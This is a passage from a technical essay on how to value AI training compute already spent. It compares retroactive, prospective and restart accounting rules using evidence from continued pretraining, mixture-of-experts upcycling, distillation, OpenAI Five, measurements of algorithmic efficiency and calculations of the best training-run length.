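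Such a conversion takes substantial further training. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes putting a new attention design into Qwen3-4B-base, an existing open model, by training it on another 85 billion tokens. The first 25 billion were in sequences of 32,000 tokens, the next 35 billion in sequences of 64,000 and the last 25 billion in sequences of 128,000. The report also describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with the new design on 400 billion tokens. Further training can also give existing models a longer context. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites YaRN, a method that adapts attention weights learned on short texts into a good starting point for long ones, so that much less training is needed.

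### Continuing from old weights

A warm start begins a training run from an existing model's weights. In continued pretraining, the developer loads the weights, raises the learning rate again (most runs lower it towards the end) and trains on new data, often mixed with some of the old data so that the model forgets less. The developer can also enlarge the model by stacking copies of its layers on top, or by adding units to each layer in a way that initially preserves the model's outputs.

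Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how well this works in more than 450 training runs. They trained small base models on D₁ tokens of web text, then continued for D₂ tokens on code or mathematics, or on the original data with an enlarged model. The final loss followed

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where E here stands for the loss that no training removes, and A and the three α are positive constants. The factor with α₁ is the benefit of the old training, since a larger D₁ gives the second stage a better start. The term α₃ log D₁ is the cost. It reduces the exponent on D₂, so the longer the base has trained, the less each increase in new training lowers the loss. Equations without this term fitted the results less well for every method they tried.

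The prospective rule leaves this cost out. Liew and Kato use their equation to work out when a developer should discard the old weights and train from scratch.

A related effect is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning new things. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for it in language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which it had never seen, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

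Training on other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model got worse at learning it. The decline began after the first cycle for the models with 5 million and 12 million parameters, and only after the seventh for the one with 83 million, which had by then been trained on 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per parameter. Larger models declined later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. The decline also occurred when the languages were mixed, so abrupt changes of data are not the only cause. The researchers did not find a specific mechanism they could counteract, and their largest model is tiny by current standards.

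*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) also reports that longer pretraining can make later adaptation worse. *FIRE* (2026) likewise found that plasticity loss grew with the length of pretraining, but a model whose weights the researchers had completely reset still did worse than the one that kept them. Longer pretraining can therefore make old weights a poorer starting point without making it better to start again, at least when the second training stage is as long as the one in *FIRE*.

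### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture of experts replaces some of its blocks with several parallel ones, the experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters without a matching rise in compute per token. Developers can build such a model from a dense one by "upcycling":

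1. They copy each of the dense model's feed-forward blocks (the layers that process each token separately) several times, for example eight, to form the experts.
2. They copy all other weights unchanged and give the router random weights.
3. They continue training, so that the experts can become different from one another.

The experts start out identical, so the new model at first performs exactly like the dense one, whichever experts the router picks. Starting from identical copies is also the method's weakness. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, suggest that the experts struggle to specialise because copies of a well-trained block are already near a good solution. Their loss equation has the same form as the one for continued pretraining, including the term that slows learning as D₁ grows.

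Earlier studies disagreed about whether upcycling is worthwhile. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found in 2022 that a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, then converted to a mixture of experts and trained on another 0.4 trillion, matched a mixture of experts trained from scratch on 2.4 trillion. In that case, each dense token was worth as much as a mixture-of-experts token, which is the value the retroactive rule assigns. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2024 that a mixture of experts trained from scratch caught up with an upcycled one after fewer tokens than the dense model had used, so the dense tokens were worth less.

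Liew and colleagues attribute the conflict to model size and the length of both training stages. They calculated a threshold, D*, for the number of training tokens. A dense model trained on D* tokens, then upcycled and trained on D* more, is no better than a mixture of experts trained from scratch on D* tokens, so the dense training has contributed nothing, which is the assumption behind the restart rule. For eight experts built from a dense model with 1 billion parameters, D* is about 4 billion tokens, and it is lower for larger models.

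Their fitted equations can also be applied to a base model trained for longer. If that 1-billion-parameter model has had 100 billion dense tokens, upcycling it with 10 billion more gives the same loss as training from scratch on about 16 billion, so the earlier training saves about 6 billion tokens. If the upcycling instead lasts for 100 billion tokens, a run from scratch needs only about 85 billion to reach the same loss, so starting from the old weights is worse than starting over. These numbers come from models with at most 7 billion parameters in total, so they are a poor guide to the exact threshold for frontier models. But they show that the rule that applies can change during a single training run, as the head start wears off.

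### Distillation

Distillation carries over a model's behaviour instead of its weights, so the new model (the student) can have a different architecture from the old one (the teacher).

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares students trained from a teacher model with models of the same size trained directly on data. Distillation did better if the teacher was large enough and had trained for long enough. But for any given teacher, direct training did better once the student's compute was large enough. The compute already spent on a teacher therefore helps with the early part of a new run, but a developer who wants the most capable model possible will eventually gain more from the data than from the teacher.

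The subsidy can pass through several generations of models. Epoch AI gives an example from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which based a version of its reasoning model R1 on the older V2.5, then partly distilled V3 from that version. Some of the value of V2.5's training thus reached V3, though V3's compute figure would not include the compute used to train V2.5.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI once tested a heavily altered old model against a new one trained from scratch with the same final methods. The old model, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It learned by reinforcement learning, mostly from games against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a run that lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, with about 180 days of actual training. During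 that time, the team kept changing the network, the information it received and the actions it could take, and the game's publisher released new versions.

To avoid restarting training after each change, the team developed a set of techniques called surgery and used them successfully more than twenty times, about once every two weeks. The changed network was always meant to play as well as the old one. For instance, when the team added units to a layer, it gave them random incoming weights but set their outgoing weights to zero. The next layer therefore received the same signals as before, and training could later move the zeros to useful values. The weights for new observations of the game also started at zero.

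Some changes did not allow an exact match. In August 2018 the team doubled the size of the network's memory, which took the model from 44 million to 157 million parameters. Setting the new weights to zero would have kept the new memory units permanently identical to one another, so the team used random values just small enough not to hurt the play. When the team gave the network control of a new action, it slowly raised the share of training games with that control from none to all. After changing the network's shape, the team held the learning rate at zero for several hours while the optimizer adjusted.

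On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0, and it later won 99.4 percent of 7,257 public games. Berner and colleagues put its training compute at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days at the time of the match and 820 when they switched it off. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. These totals cover only the machines that updated the weights, which accounted for roughly 30 percent of the cost.

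The team then trained a second system from scratch, using the final network, game version and settings. This run, called Rerun, lasted about two months, from May 18 to July 12, 2019, and used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute. The new system won over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
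| Start | random weights, early methods | random weights, final methods |
| Duration | 10 months (180 days of training) | about 2 months |
| Training compute, petaflop/s-days | 820 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Successful surgeries | more than 20 | none |
| Result | beat the world champions | beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games |

The retroactive rule fails badly here. It values all 820 units at the efficiency of the final methods, so it rates OpenAI Five more than five times as high as Rerun, which was the stronger player. The prospective rule could explain the result if compute in the first run was on average less than 18 percent as efficient as compute in Rerun. That is possible, since much of the first run's compute went into older versions of the game and settings that the team later dropped. But Berner and colleagues report that the altered model levelled off at a lower skill than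 Rerun reached. Under the prospective rule, further training with the final methods should have helped both models equally.

Surgery also could not easily remove parts of the network, so OpenAI Five kept receiving obsolete inputs, which the team had fixed at constant values. Someone discovered by accident that setting one leftover group of 128 parameters to zero improved the system, which then won about 55 percent of games against the unchanged version.

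The restart rule gives the right ranking, because Rerun's strength depended only on its own 150 units and the final methods. But the rule would have been a poor guide to managing the project. At two months per run, restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10. The team also moved to a new version of the game eight days before the match with OG, which would have been impossible without the old weights. And Rerun could not have come first, since the team discovered the final methods by working on OpenAI Five. Much of what the earlier compute produced was knowledge, which raises S for every later run.

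Starting with the final methods from the first day also had a drawback. One item in the game, the Divine Rapier, sometimes caused play in the new run to get steadily worse. This hadn't happened in the original run, perhaps because the team introduced the item only after the system had learned to cooperate fully.

### Which rule fits which improvement

The table shows the best fit for each kind of improvement, assuming that a developer actually applies it to the old model.

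| Improvement | New training needed | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, tools, scaffolds | none, or fine-tuning that typically costs under 1% of the original compute | retroactive, on the tasks that benefit and for models that are large enough |
| Quantization and faster inference | little or none | retroactive for the amount of work a model can do; its capability does not rise |
| Fine-tuning and early reasoning training | under 1% to about 20% of the original compute | retroactive, after a delay for experiments |
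| Large-scale reinforcement learning | possibly as much as pretraining | prospective |
| New optimizer or pretraining data | continued pretraining, or a new run | prospective, minus a penalty that grows with the old model's training |
| New attention design, longer context | a conversion stage, such as 85 billion tokens | prospective, once the conversion is complete |
| Dense model to mixture of experts | a second stage of pretraining | close to retroactive in the best short runs, restart in long ones |
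| Architecture with no place for the old weights | a full run | restart |
| Distillation into a new model | a full run for the student | restart, with a head start that fades |

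## What measured efficiency gains say about compute already spent

To revalue compute already spent, a forecaster needs to know how much of each year's software progress applies to existing models. Published measurements estimate the total rise in software efficiency, S, by comparing separately trained models, so they don't isolate that share.

### How researchers measure software efficiency

One method fits a scaling law with a time term to models from different years. Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 came with enough information to use. They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both effects grow exponentially with the year of publication, Y:

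L = A/(N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D·e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

Here a and b are the yearly rates at which parameters and data become more effective, and Y₀ is a reference year. The equation omits the error that training cannot remove, because the data were too poor to estimate it. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. In the preferred fit, it doubled every 8.4 months (95 percent interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which means it grew a little under threefold a year.

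A model's date, Y, never changes, so this equation predicts the same loss for a 2016 model in 2020 as in 2016, regardless of what researchers discover in between.

The equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI reports that Parker Whitfill objects that this could bias the estimate badly, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents α and β change over time. These fitted almost as well, so it was unclear from the data whether better methods help large models more than small ones.

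Researchers can instead run an experiment in which they train one model with an innovation and one without it, then compare the compute each needs to reach the same loss. Hernandez and Brown ran this kind of experiment on whole networks when they retrained image classifiers.

Others track the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given benchmark score, and draw a line through the successive records. With few models, such lines can be very steep. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency grew fivefold every month, it would grow about 244-million-fold in a year.

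### What the numbers support under each rule

Each method compares complete training runs, so S measures how much compute a developer would save by training a new model with today's techniques, which is the number used in the restart rule.

A forecaster using the prospective rule needs the value of S at each date, which the measurements provide. None of these methods tests the rule's other assumption, that training improves old weights as efficiently as new ones.

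The retroactive rule requires evidence that old models themselves improved. Studies of prompting and fine-tuning provide some, because they start from a finished model. But Ho and colleagues excluded such enhancements, so their estimate of a nearly threefold efficiency gain a year covers only pretraining. Most pretraining improvements reach an old model only if its developer trains it further, so a forecaster who multiplies all past compute by this figure is using it where it is least suitable.

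### When the gain depends on scale

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT look for the individual discoveries behind that gain and describe how much of it they could account for.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time. They used a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. Most components made little difference. Better placement of the normalization steps, which keep signals inside the network at a steady size, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87. Switching from an older optimizer to AdamW improved it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by a factor of 1.44. Changing the learning rate schedule made a difference of less than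 5 percent.

They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. All the tested changes together, including the switch of architecture, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7. Multiplying 7.9 by published estimates for mixtures of experts (2), better datasets (3) and better tokenizers (1.6) gives a total of about 76 at small scale, about 1/290 of 22,000. The gap between 21.7 and 7.9 is also a reason for caution about splitting S into S₁ × S₂, since gains measured separately may not multiply.

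The team then trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew, so their efficiency advantage widened from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. By contrast, transformers with and without the newer components improved at nearly the same rate.

When the results are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for a 2023 training budget, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. A better balance between parameters and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. Together they multiply to about 3,360, and the first two account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

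That extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent can move the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, gave a gain of more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale than for any particular 2023 figure.

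If gains depend on scale, no single multiplier can revalue all old compute. The paper estimates a total gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so multiplying the compute of a run that size by 3,360 would overstate its value by a factor of about 170.

The paper's fitted curves make it possible to work through an example. With compute C in FLOP, the removable part of the loss was

transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

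LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Suppose one laboratory trained ten LSTMs with 10¹⁶ FLOP each, and another trained a single LSTM with 10¹⁷ FLOP, so each laboratory spent 10¹⁷ FLOP in total. Setting the two formulas equal gives the compute a transformer needs to match each model.

| What the laboratory does with transformers | LSTM compute | Transformer compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the ten small models | 10 × 10¹⁶ | 10 × 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
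| Repeats the one large model | 10¹⁷ | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |
| Spends the whole budget again on one model | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ to match it | 10¹⁷ | 37 |

The retroactive rule multiplies both laboratories' 10¹⁷ FLOP by the same S. If S is supposed to show what a developer could achieve by spending the whole budget again, it should be 37. But neither laboratory owns a model that good, and the gains on the models they do own are 7 and 14. (The published exponents are rounded, so these figures are approximate.)

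This arithmetic may also explain part of the disagreement between published growth rates. In an online discussion of why some estimates are threefold a year and others tenfold, one participant wondered whether there was a "prospective vs retrospective difference", without defining the terms. One possible reading is that a researcher looking forward from an old model asks how little compute would now repeat it, which gives 14 for the large LSTM, while a researcher looking back from a new model asks how much compute the old method would have needed, which gives 37. Nobody in the discussion suggested that old compute gains value, so the remark is unrelated to the choice between the prospective and retroactive rules. The reply offered simpler explanations, that progress had probably sped up and that the threefold figure covered only pretraining.

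The choice of baseline can make algorithms appear to improve when they haven't. Gundlach's team considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in receiving more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, because the advantage widens with scale, but it stays at twice that of dense transformers.

How much this distorts a forecast depends on what AI companies measure. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that they measure algorithmic progress every few months. If so, scale dependence would inflate their figures only slightly, because comparing new methods with recent ones leaves little time for scale to change the result. Davidson calls on companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

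### An old model that every improvement still fits

The 3.7-fold gain from rebalancing parameters and data is a useful test case because it required no new architecture. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, a recipe named after their model, Chinchilla.

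For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the equations in Gundlach's paper give these two models:

| Recipe | Parameters | Training tokens | Removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.53 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.43 |

A developer who owns the first model can bring its loss down to 0.43 by training it on about 62 billion more tokens. This takes about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, because each token has to pass through all 50 billion parameters. Training the smaller model from scratch takes less compute, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, even though the old weights could all be reused.

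The prospective rule would have predicted that continuing takes only about 10²² FLOP, because it assumes that training the old model becomes as efficient as training a new one. This calculation ignores any overhead from resuming a finished run, which would make continuing look even worse. It also treats the Chinchilla equation as exact and assumes the developer followed the 2020 recipe, although according to the paper, the recipes behind many real models are unknown.

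### Repeating an old capability and advancing the frontier

The compute needed to reproduce an old capability can fall much faster than the frontier advances. Researchers can observe this fall directly from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. To measure how far new methods have advanced the frontier, they need to know what the old methods would have achieved with far more compute. Usually nobody has tried the old methods at that scale, so researchers extrapolate from smaller runs.

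One calculation of catch-up progress, for models from 2023 to 2025, gave about 60-fold a year. At every fifth point on an index that averages ten benchmarks, a line was drawn through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average of the slopes, and the median was 16-fold. Epoch AI's literature survey lists the author's overall estimate as 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

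A critic pointed out that the detailed results ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, which suggests the method is too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter. The critic also suspected that the result was driven by Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people think used compute inefficiently. Excluding them lowered the average from 60 to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection.

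Other problems are that later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. Many proprietary models also lack reliable compute figures. If one of these models was the first to reach a score, and did so efficiently, the line for that score starts too high and falls too steeply.

Developers can catch up to existing capabilities quickly even when the frontier advances more slowly. Once a model reaches a given level of capability, other developers know that level is possible and can train smaller models on its outputs. This distillation lets them reach existing capabilities with less compute but does not by itself produce higher ones.

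If the 60-fold estimate is right, the compute needed to match an old model halves every two months. Owning the old model then soon saves little money compared with training an equivalent one, whether or not the old model can still be improved. A forecaster who used 60 as S in the retroactive rule would mistake this fall in replacement cost for a rise in the old model's capability.

### How much of the gain comes from data

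An LSTM's weights are no use in a transformer, but a better dataset can help any model that is trained further. The value of compute already spent therefore depends partly on how much progress comes from better data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used small experiments to separate the effects of better data and better model recipes. They chose a public recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Data therefore contributed about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

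The study used benchmarks because loss on a fixed text does not fairly compare models trained on different data. Benchmarks made the results noisier and may have favoured datasets that resemble the benchmark questions. If so, the true share of efficiency gains due to data would be smaller than measured.

Epoch AI reached a similar view by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If training efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold over that period, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. Better data, on which AI companies spend billions of dollars, could explain much of the rest. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so Epoch AI was not convinced that better data is enough to account for the difference.

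If data accounts for most recent progress, the prospective rule fits recent years better than the restart rule, apart from the penalty for weights that have already trained for a long time. In the earlier period, though, developers who switched from LSTMs to transformers had to start training again, and that switch made up 72 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gain that Gundlach's team reconstructed for 2012 to 2023. Their reconstruction left out data as a source of progress, which raises the architecture's share.

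The yearly rates from these studies differ partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | pretraining, by loss | a little under 3 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023 | known innovations, at the growing scale of notable models | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | public recipes and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9, if the two gains multiply |
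| Records for least compute | 2023–2025 | catch-up on benchmarks, with some post-training | 16 (median) to 60 (weighted average) |
| Epoch AI | best guess in 2026 | all training, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) |

### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its pretraining progress since GPT-3.5, based on perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed this measure as a common standard for AI developers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the same as the loss in a scaling law.

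OpenAI measured 13 models before any post-training, always on the same unpublished sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a new model assigned to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

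This does not mean that software efficiency is growing seven times as fast. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against training FLOP. Without the FLOP figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger runs. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

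A model's loss on a fixed text depends only on its weights. GPT-4's original weights predict OpenAI's code exactly as well now as in 2023, despite years of progress in pretraining methods. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) argues that the sudden improvement in 2026 came largely from such accumulated progress. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then combined two years of research in a new model in about March 2026. If that is right, S rose inside the laboratory for two years while OpenAI's base models gained little from it, because the improvements needed a new training run. The retroactive rule would have credited the old models with each improvement as soon as researchers found it.

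Post-training improvements, however, do not show up in this record. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in post-training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. This pattern is the best recent evidence for the retroactive rule, because base models of about the same quality became much more capable. But the gains also required new compute, and similar losses do not prove that OpenAI reused the same weights.

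A second measurement from November 2026 covers capability after all training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

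Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. When software progress speeds up without matching growth in compute, the retroactive and prospective totals diverge. But the index measures capability, so a doubling of its growth rate does not by itself show how much faster S is rising.

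There is also a less dramatic explanation, which is that Anthropic may have gained from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at the time of the first reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was an index of coding tasks in which models get only five attempts and no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

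If the explanation is that Anthropic started late on reasoning training, its earlier pretraining would have gained value when the method arrived, because a developer can apply reasoning training to a base model it already has. If AI assistance instead led mainly to better pretraining methods, most of the gain would go to compute that Anthropic spent afterwards.

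## How long to train, and what a limit on training does

When an improvement helps only later training, a developer can gain by waiting for better methods before starting a run. But if it has to release the model by a certain date, waiting also shortens the run. Under the restart rule, a longer run uses more compute but older methods, so the best length is between the shortest and longest possible runs.

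### The best length for a run

Suppose a laboratory has to release a model at time T and has a constant number of chips, so c does not change. If it trains for L years, it fixes its methods at T − L, when software efficiency was lower than at release by a factor of exp(g_S·L). The finished model then has

E = S(T) × c × L × exp(−g_S·L)

Making the run slightly longer raises its compute at the proportional rate 1/L and lowers the efficiency of its methods at the rate g_S. E is largest when these two rates are equal:

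L = 1/g_S

If software improves fivefold a year, g_S is ln 5 and the best training length is about 7.5 months. If software improves threefold a year, the best length is about 11 months.

A run of this length, 1/g_S years, produces 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the effective compute that a laboratory that had always trained at the same rate would have under the prospective rule. After a long period of constant spending, the prospective total is S·c/g_S. A run of 1/g_S years would reach the same total if it used the release date's methods throughout. The restarted run uses the same amount of compute, but its methods are 1/g_S years old at release, and software efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) in that time. The share is the same for every release date, so effective compute still grows fivefold a year under the restart rule.

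A laboratory loses little if its training run is somewhat shorter or longer than the best length. With fivefold yearly progress, a three-month run gets 73 percent of the best result, a six-month run 98 percent and a year-long run 88 percent. The loss is large only for very short runs, such as one month (32 percent), or very long ones, such as two years (35 percent).

The best training length is shorter for a laboratory that trains models one after another and wants its newest model to be as good as possible at all times, not just on release day. That model is L/2 old on average, which introduces a further factor of exp(−g_S·L/2) when averaged on a logarithmic scale. The best length then falls to 2/(3g_S), or 5 months at fivefold yearly progress.

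### Better chips and changes during a run

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to a developer who buys chips and wants the most compute per dollar by a deadline. This developer also has reason to wait because chips get cheaper. With hardware progress alone, at the rate the team estimated, the best run lasted 3.6 years. Adding Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in software efficiency over seven years cut this to 1.2 years. Budgets were also growing fast, and a developer who waited for more money as well would train for only 6.5 months.

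Growing budgets matter much less if the developer can add new chips during the run, because it can start before it has all the money. A calculation added to the article in May 2026 gives 10.2 months for that case, with the software still fixed at the start.

Epoch AI later repeated the calculation for hardware and software together, with software improving threefold a year, and got 8.6 months (confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2). According to Epoch AI's latest figures, chip performance per dollar has improved faster since 2023, by a factor of 1.49 a year. The table's last column uses that rate.

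| Software improvement per year | Best length with constant chips | Best length if the developer also waits for cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 17 months | 11 months |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 8 months |
| 5-fold | 7.5 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 5.2 months | 4.4 months |
| 50-fold | 3.1 months | 2.8 months |

How long to train depends far more on the estimate of software progress than on the price of chips. Epoch AI's interval of 2-fold to 50-fold progress a year allows training runs of anywhere from three months to almost a year and a half.

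All these lengths assume that a developer cannot adopt new methods during a run. A commenter on *The longest training run* objected that developers regularly save their runs and can resume them with an improved learning method. The commenter thought runs were short mainly because researchers had not settled on the best architectures, and because they wanted to publish.

If some improvements can enter during the run, the best length depends on how fast each kind arrives. Let g_f be the growth rate of everything fixed at the start and g_m the growth rate of everything the developer can upgrade along the way. Then

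L = ln(1 + g_m/g_f)/g_m

If chips stay constant, software improves fivefold a year, and a run can adopt half of that improvement (on a logarithmic scale) while it is under way, the best run length rises from 7.5 to 10.3 months. The finished model is then worth 50 percent of the prospective value instead of 37 percent. The same formula covers growing hardware. If the run keeps its starting software, but the developer's training capacity grows fivefold a year and the developer adds new chips to the run as they arrive, the best length is 5.2 months and the model is again worth 50 percent of the prospective value.

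Under the prospective rule, where a developer can add any improvement at any point in training, there is no best training length, and the developer should never stop.

### Recent runs and releases

Frontier runs have been shorter than these limits but have grown longer. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, for around two months on about 16,000 chips. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in about May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The central estimates imply runs of about 4 months at the start of 2025 and 7 to 8 months at the end of 2026. The second figure is an extrapolation and a poor guide to any particular model.

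Developers release models more often than this. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), it released the next full version, GPT-6 Astra, in early September 2026, nearly 13 months after GPT-5. Smaller updates such as GPT-5.1 came in between. By mid-September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* included a score for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's.

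The gaps between releases don't reliably show how long training runs last. A company can train several models at once, so a pretraining run may last longer than the gap between releases. It can also release a new model without a new pretraining run, by doing more post-training on an old base, as OpenAI probably did with o3.

Developers keep starting new pretraining runs, which is weak evidence for the restart rule. The prospective rule gives them no reason to start over, but a developer whose compute has grown several-fold also wants a larger model, and would often start again for that reason even if every new training method worked equally well on the old weights.

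### Why runs are not shorter

With tenfold software progress, the best training run on a constant set of chips lasts about five months, and faster progress would shorten it. A developer who wants the same compute in less time has to use more chips at once, which gets harder as the number grows.

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text, combine their results and update the weights. The next step cannot begin until the update is done. A run on 15 trillion tokens, in batches of 15 million, takes a million steps, or 58 days at five seconds per step. Adding chips can make each step faster, but each chip then does less arithmetic between exchanges of data, so communication takes up a larger share of the time. The developer can instead use larger batches and take fewer steps, but beyond a certain batch size, extra text adds little to what the model learns from each step.

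Larger clusters also break down more often. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook for Meta's language model OPT. Its developers could not train on 128 machines for more than a day or two without a failure that someone had to find and fix. The article counts failures as a reason for shorter runs, but a developer who shortens a run by adding machines will have more failures per day.

Developers who rent chips face a stronger version of the same trade-off. Because prices keep falling, they have an incentive to wait until shortly before the deadline and then train briefly on very many chips. Sevilla and colleagues did not study this case in depth, and expected their model not to apply when a run needs only a small share of the chips available for rent.

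Post-training and safety tests delay release, and a shorter pretraining run does not remove that delay. If they take two months, software improves by about 31 percent in that time, so the model is worth 24 percent less than one released straight after pretraining with equally recent methods. The best length of the pretraining run stays at 1/g_S, because the delay multiplies the value of every possible run by the same factor.

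### A limit on training compute

A government or a laboratory might limit training without limiting research. If all training stopped, better software would still raise the retroactive total, but it would improve finished models only through gains that need no training, such as better scaffolds. If software progress were fivefold a year and such gains made up a third of it on a logarithmic scale, finished models would still gain about 1.7-fold a year.

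A partial limit gives a more interesting comparison. Suppose a laboratory has trained at a constant rate for many years and then has to cut its training compute to one tenth. Software efficiency keeps growing fivefold a year. After t years, relative to the day of the cut:

retroactive: at least 5ᵗ

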